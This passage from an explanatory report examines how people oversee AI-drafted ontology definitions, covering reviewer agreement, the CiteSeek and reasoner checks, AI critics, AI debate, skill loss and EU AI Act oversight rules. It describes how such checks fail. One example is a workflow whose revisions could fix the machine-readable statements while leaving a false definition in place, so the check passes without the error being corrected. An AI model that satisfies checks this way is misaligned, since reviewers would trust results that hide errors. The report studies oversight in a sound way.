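The two generalists catch 56 errors instead of 69, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5. One specialist alone does better than both of them. A second generalist also takes more time and can add false alarms. If each generalist wrongly flags 10% of correct definitions, the pair could flag up to 19%.

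The experiment by Jain and colleagues shows the same problem in real data. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. If five people with that accuracy made unrelated mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority votes, based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. The comparison is rough because some raters were better than others and the team counted ties as "inaccurate", but the most likely reason for most of the gap is that raters tended to get the same sentences wrong.

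Letting reviewers confer can make their judgments worse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), panels of judges discussed which of two claims was true. When the judges were alike, those in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than those in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. The pattern reversed when the judges were diverse. An ontology team would therefore do well to pair reviewers with different backgrounds and have them record their verdicts before seeing each other's, as the DRAGON-AI evaluators did.

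### Putting the evidence beside the draft

A reviewer who doesn't know a fact can still catch an error if the fact is in front of them. This is why the Cell Ontology requires editors to check every assertion in an AI draft against its references. Finding the right passage takes time, though, and the draft's references may be poorly chosen.

CiteSeek, a tool from the group that built DRAGON-AI, does part of this search automatically. Tan and colleagues describe it as breaking a draft into separate assertions and checking each one against the literature. Caufield, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *CurateGPT*, explain how it handles a claim:

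1. An LLM turns the claim into search terms. In one of the paper's examples, the search finds nothing without this step.
2. The software sends the terms to PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and retrieves matching records.
3. The LLM reads the records and labels them according to whether they support the claim, partly support it, refute it, disagree with a detail or have no bearing on it.
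4. The editor gets a summary with a link to each paper.

Splitting the text into separate claims is useful in itself because it gives a novice something specific to look up, such as "the foramen rotundum is an opening in the pterygoid bone." But CiteSeek mostly uses titles and abstracts, and few abstracts would mention where such a well-known hole is. It would probably report no evidence, and the novice wouldn't know whether the claim is false or just too basic to appear in an abstract.

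Caufield and colleagues don't report how many false claims CiteSeek catches. The tool finds support for the claims in all four of their worked examples, and two of those examples show how an error could go undetected.

In one example, an editor uses CurateGPT to add the African turquoise killifish to an ontology of animal breeds. The tool drafts a definition that calls the fish a "vertebrate breed", and CiteSeek then finds papers confirming that researchers use it to study ageing. That claim is true, but the killifish is a species, not a breed. The check shown doesn't cover the definition's genus (the broader category it assigns the fish to), which is the doubtful part.

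In another example, CiteSeek checks whether chorionic villus sampling, a prenatal test, diagnoses genetic disease in a fetus. It finds evidence in another ontology's definition of the test. The claim is true, but a tool that accepts ontologies as evidence could also confirm "glutaminergic" by finding the same mistake in another ontology.

What a tool shows raters also affects their accuracy. Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of an assistant on sentences the AI was unsure about. Some showed only search results and quotations, while others added the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. Raters relied too much on the versions that gave a verdict. With search results and quotations alone, they did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong, which raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

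CiteSeek's "supports" label is a verdict, so given this result, an editor might do better to read the passage before seeing the label. The editor would still need to read it carefully. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists saw the passages an AI cited, and those who thought at least one supported the AI's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one.

The benefit also shrank as raters gained practice. Eventually the search results no longer helped, and the versions with verdicts made people less accurate. A team that adopts such a tool should therefore test it again after its editors have used it for a while.

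### Checking a draft against the ontology

Software can check some properties of a definition without getting tired or needing a neuroscientist. Feng and colleagues built a workflow that tests drafts against the ontology they are meant for:

1. An LLM writes a definition from the term's name and the names and definitions of its parent terms.
2. The LLM converts the definition into statements that software can use, each with a relation and an object, such as "part of: sphenoid bone".
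3. The software looks up every relation and object in the ontology. If it can't find one, it tells the LLM which, and the LLM writes a new definition. This can happen up to five times.
4. If the lookup succeeds, the software adds the statements to a copy of the ontology and runs a reasoner, a program that finds contradictions. If the new term causes one, the LLM revises the statements, again up to five times.

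Two measures describe the results:

Entity Error Rate (EER) = drafts that fail the lookup / all drafts

Logical Inconsistency Rate (LIR) = drafts that cause a contradiction / drafts that pass the lookup

The team tested the workflow on terms that were new or newly defined in the Disease Ontology and Uberon. They also made a "stress set" of 973 Uberon terms with strong logical constraints, where contradictions should be easiest to find. The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, with and without extra training on ontology data:

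| Test set | Extra training | EER at first | EER after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease Ontology 2024 | No | 67.0% | 37.8% |
| Disease Ontology 2024 | Yes | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Uberon stress set | No | 52.3% | 2.5% |
| Uberon stress set | Yes | 40.3% | 2.4% |

These large reductions mean editors read fewer drafts that refer to things the ontology doesn't contain. But a lower EER doesn't necessarily mean that more of the definitions are true, and the team didn't ask experts to check this.

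Repeated attempts, rather than the feedback, could explain the fall to 2.5% on the stress set. If each attempt independently had a 52.3% chance of failing, 0.523⁶, or 2.0%, of terms would fail all six times, which is close to the actual figure. On the Disease Ontology, the same calculation gives 9%, far below the actual 37.8%, so some terms there must have failed persistently. A comparison with plain retries would show how much the feedback helps.

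On the stress set without extra training, the average BERTScore, which measures similarity to the human definitions, was 0.602 both before and after the retries. Feng and colleagues take such results as a sign that the retries preserve the quality of the text, but the EER also fell by 50 percentage points without the definitions becoming any more like the correct ones.

The lookup also tests only the statements that the LLM extracts, which may not match what the definition means. On the stress set, only 21% of the extracted statements matched ones in the ontology, even with extra training, compared with 63% for the Disease Ontology in 2024. Some mismatches may come from wrong definitions rather than bad extraction, but a draft can still pass because the software checked the wrong statements.

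### What a reasoner can find

Logical checks can catch errors that are hard for people to notice. Tan and colleagues give the example of the taste receptor cell, which earlier versions of the Cell Ontology described as part of the tongue. Insects have taste receptor cells but no tongue, so the description was wrong even though it sounds right. The ontology now records which animals have a given cell type, so a reasoner can flag a statement like this before an editor publishes it.

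A reasoner can only use the constraints that people have written down. In the 2023 Disease Ontology, only 26 of 11,454 terms had strong constraints, so the LIR of zero throughout for its new terms is little evidence that their definitions were true. Feng and colleagues also had to use a reasoner that misses some contradictions, because a more thorough one failed to finish even with 400 gigabytes of memory.

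The revisions in the workflow's last step reduced contradictory drafts on the Uberon stress set from 28 of 950 to 4 of 950 for Qwen with extra training, but only from 11 of 914 to 10 of 914 for the similarly trained Llama model. More importantly, they change only the statements that software reads, not the definition that people read. If a draft said that all taste receptor cells are in the tongue, the workflow could remove the tongue from the statements and leave it in the definition. The LIR would improve, but the ontology would gain the kind of mismatch that the OBO Foundry warns about. It would be safer to have a person review any draft that causes a contradiction, with the contradiction attached.

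### The pterygoid bone passes the lookup

Feng and colleagues use the swap of "pterygoid bone" for "sphenoid bone" to show why similarity scores aren't enough. But their lookup wouldn't catch the swap either, because both bones are in Uberon and "part of: pterygoid bone" would resolve. ZFIN's *pterygoid bone* entry lists the identifier UBERON:0010389, and its *sphenoid bone* entry lists UBERON:0001677.

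The reasoner could detect the false definition only if the ontology contained something that ruled it out, such as a statement that the pterygoid bone doesn't occur in an animal that has the foramen.

The reference may also be flawed. According to ZFIN, Uberon defines the pterygoid bone as corresponding to the inner plate of the pterygoid process in humans. But the synonyms in that entry include both "inner plate of pterygoid process" and "lateral pterygoid plate", which is the outer plate. Software that looked up either name would find the same term and report no problem.

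An automatic check is good at catching invented terms but often misses real terms used in the wrong place. Once it has removed the drafts with invented terms, the remaining errors are rarer and look more like correct definitions. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so editors should read drafts that have passed automatic checks as carefully as any others.

### AI critics

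An AI critic is an LLM that points out possible faults in a text. It could help reviewers who don't notice that anything is wrong. For example, a novice has no reason to look up the pterygoid bone until a critic flags it, but can then check it on an anatomy website in a minute.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran the first large test, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained an LLM at OpenAI on critiques that people had written of short summaries. In one example, the summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it was set in a video game. They then asked people to find as many faults as they could in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the LLM.

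People with the critiques found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. The best evidence that these were real faults comes from summaries that other people had written to be misleading, each usually with one deliberate flaw:

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

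People raised more valid objections with the critiques, but invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The share of objections that were valid hardly changed, so the critiques did not just make people more willing to object. Even with this help, people missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

These results may not carry over to specialist subjects, because the tasks were simple compared with problems that take deep expertise, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws*. Anyone could check a critique of a summary by reading the original passage, but a curator has no passage that shows where a nerve cell's axon goes. Recchia and colleagues also warn that a judge can reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. If a reviewer rejects the pterygoid definition because a critic calls it too short, the editor may lengthen it without correcting the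 bone. Their collection of flawed answers in medicine, science and other fields marks where each error is, so researchers can test whether judges reject answers for the right reason.

Carro and colleagues tested people on topics they didn't know well, but used two opposing AIs instead of a single critic. The ten topics were scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one claim, and then chose again. In a comparison condition, people questioned a single AI that argued for one claim, sometimes the false one.

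| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI arguing for one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with a weighted vote among several people | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both debate results are statistically significant. Accuracy started low because the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a mistaken view of the topic. The debate gave people reasons to doubt that view, whereas the single AI left them about as accurate as before.

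The gains are modest, since guessing would get half of these questions right. When the second question was about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily be due to chance. For an ontology, the lesson is to show the reviewer the arguments for both "sphenoid" and "pterygoid", since a single fluent argument may not help a reviewer who doesn't know the answer.

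Tools for reading many AI texts at once may also help. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual interface for checking AI-written explanations. In a short session, people found more problematic explanations with it than with a simpler tool.

### When the critic is wrong

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work that AI critics also invent problems. And when a critic is right more often than the person using it, the person may not improve on its results. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which reviews computer code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

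*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a large pilot of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 scientific conference. People valued the reviews for finding technical mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked, but complained of factual errors, misreadings, nitpicking and excessive length. They also warned that the reviews could mislead decision-makers.

Good presentation can mislead current models as well as human reviewers. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of research plans that differed by one planted flaw and asked which was better. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choice sometimes depended on which plan came first. They tended to prefer specific, conventional and clearly described procedures even when the flaw was in those details. An LLM critic might likewise approve a false definition because it is precise and in the house style, especially if the same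 model wrote the definition.

Showing all reviewers the same critique can also make their mistakes more alike, which reduces the value of having several reviewers. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique caused the narrower spread, but an editor can avoid the risk by having reviewers give a first opinion before they read the critique.

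People may be especially slow to question an AI that is too critical. The Greek teachers corrected harsh grades less fully when they thought an AI had proposed them. In EduPanel, Dong and colleagues found that raters caught 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh, but there were only 26 planted errors, so this difference is weak evidence. If ontology editors behave the same way, an invented criticism could lead them to change a correct definition. An AI critic should therefore have to name the disputed words and give a source, so that the editor checks the claim instead of accepting it.

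### Keeping reviewers competent

All of these measures work better with reviewers who know the subject, and people learn a subject partly by doing the work that AI now does for them. Editors who write definitions of neurons have to find out where each neuron's axon goes, which they may not do if they only approve drafts.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a similar worry about programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging, the skill most like reviewing. The AI group finished the tasks slightly faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

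People who asked the assistant to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, did much better in the quiz than those who left the work to it. But Shen and Tamkin didn't assign these habits at random, so the people who asked questions may have done better because they were keener to learn.

The strongest evidence against the worry comes from a different skill, writing cover letters. In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues had people practise with or without an AI tool, then tested them a day later without it. Those who had practised with AI improved more, despite putting in less effort. In a second experiment, seeing an AI-written example worked as well as using the tool, so people apparently learned by studying a good example.

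Both results could hold for ontology editors. They may well learn the form of a good definition from AI drafts, since it is visible on the page. They are less likely to learn a fact, such as that the axon of a mitral cell leaves the olfactory bulb, especially if the draft gets it wrong. Nobody has tested this with editors, but a cautious team could have newcomers write some definitions themselves before they see the AI's version. This would also give them an answer to compare with the draft. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to decide first.

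Planting a few wrong definitions in the queue would keep reviewers in practice and show whether they are still catching errors. It would also make errors less rare, which helps people notice them. A short checklist, like the one that prompted NASA's scientists to look up citations, can cover checks that require no expertise.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These usually include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and marking students' work, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Drafting ontology definitions isn't a listed purpose, so the Cell Ontology's editors have no such duty unless their tool becomes part of a regulated product.

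Article 14 is mainly about how companies design these systems. A high-risk system must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

The Act doesn't say how much subject knowledge counts as competence, and awareness of automation bias is weak protection without that knowledge. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, but flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately, with some exceptions for policing and border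 control. Separate checks are a good idea, but they add little if both people would make the same mistake.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on in May 2026, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.
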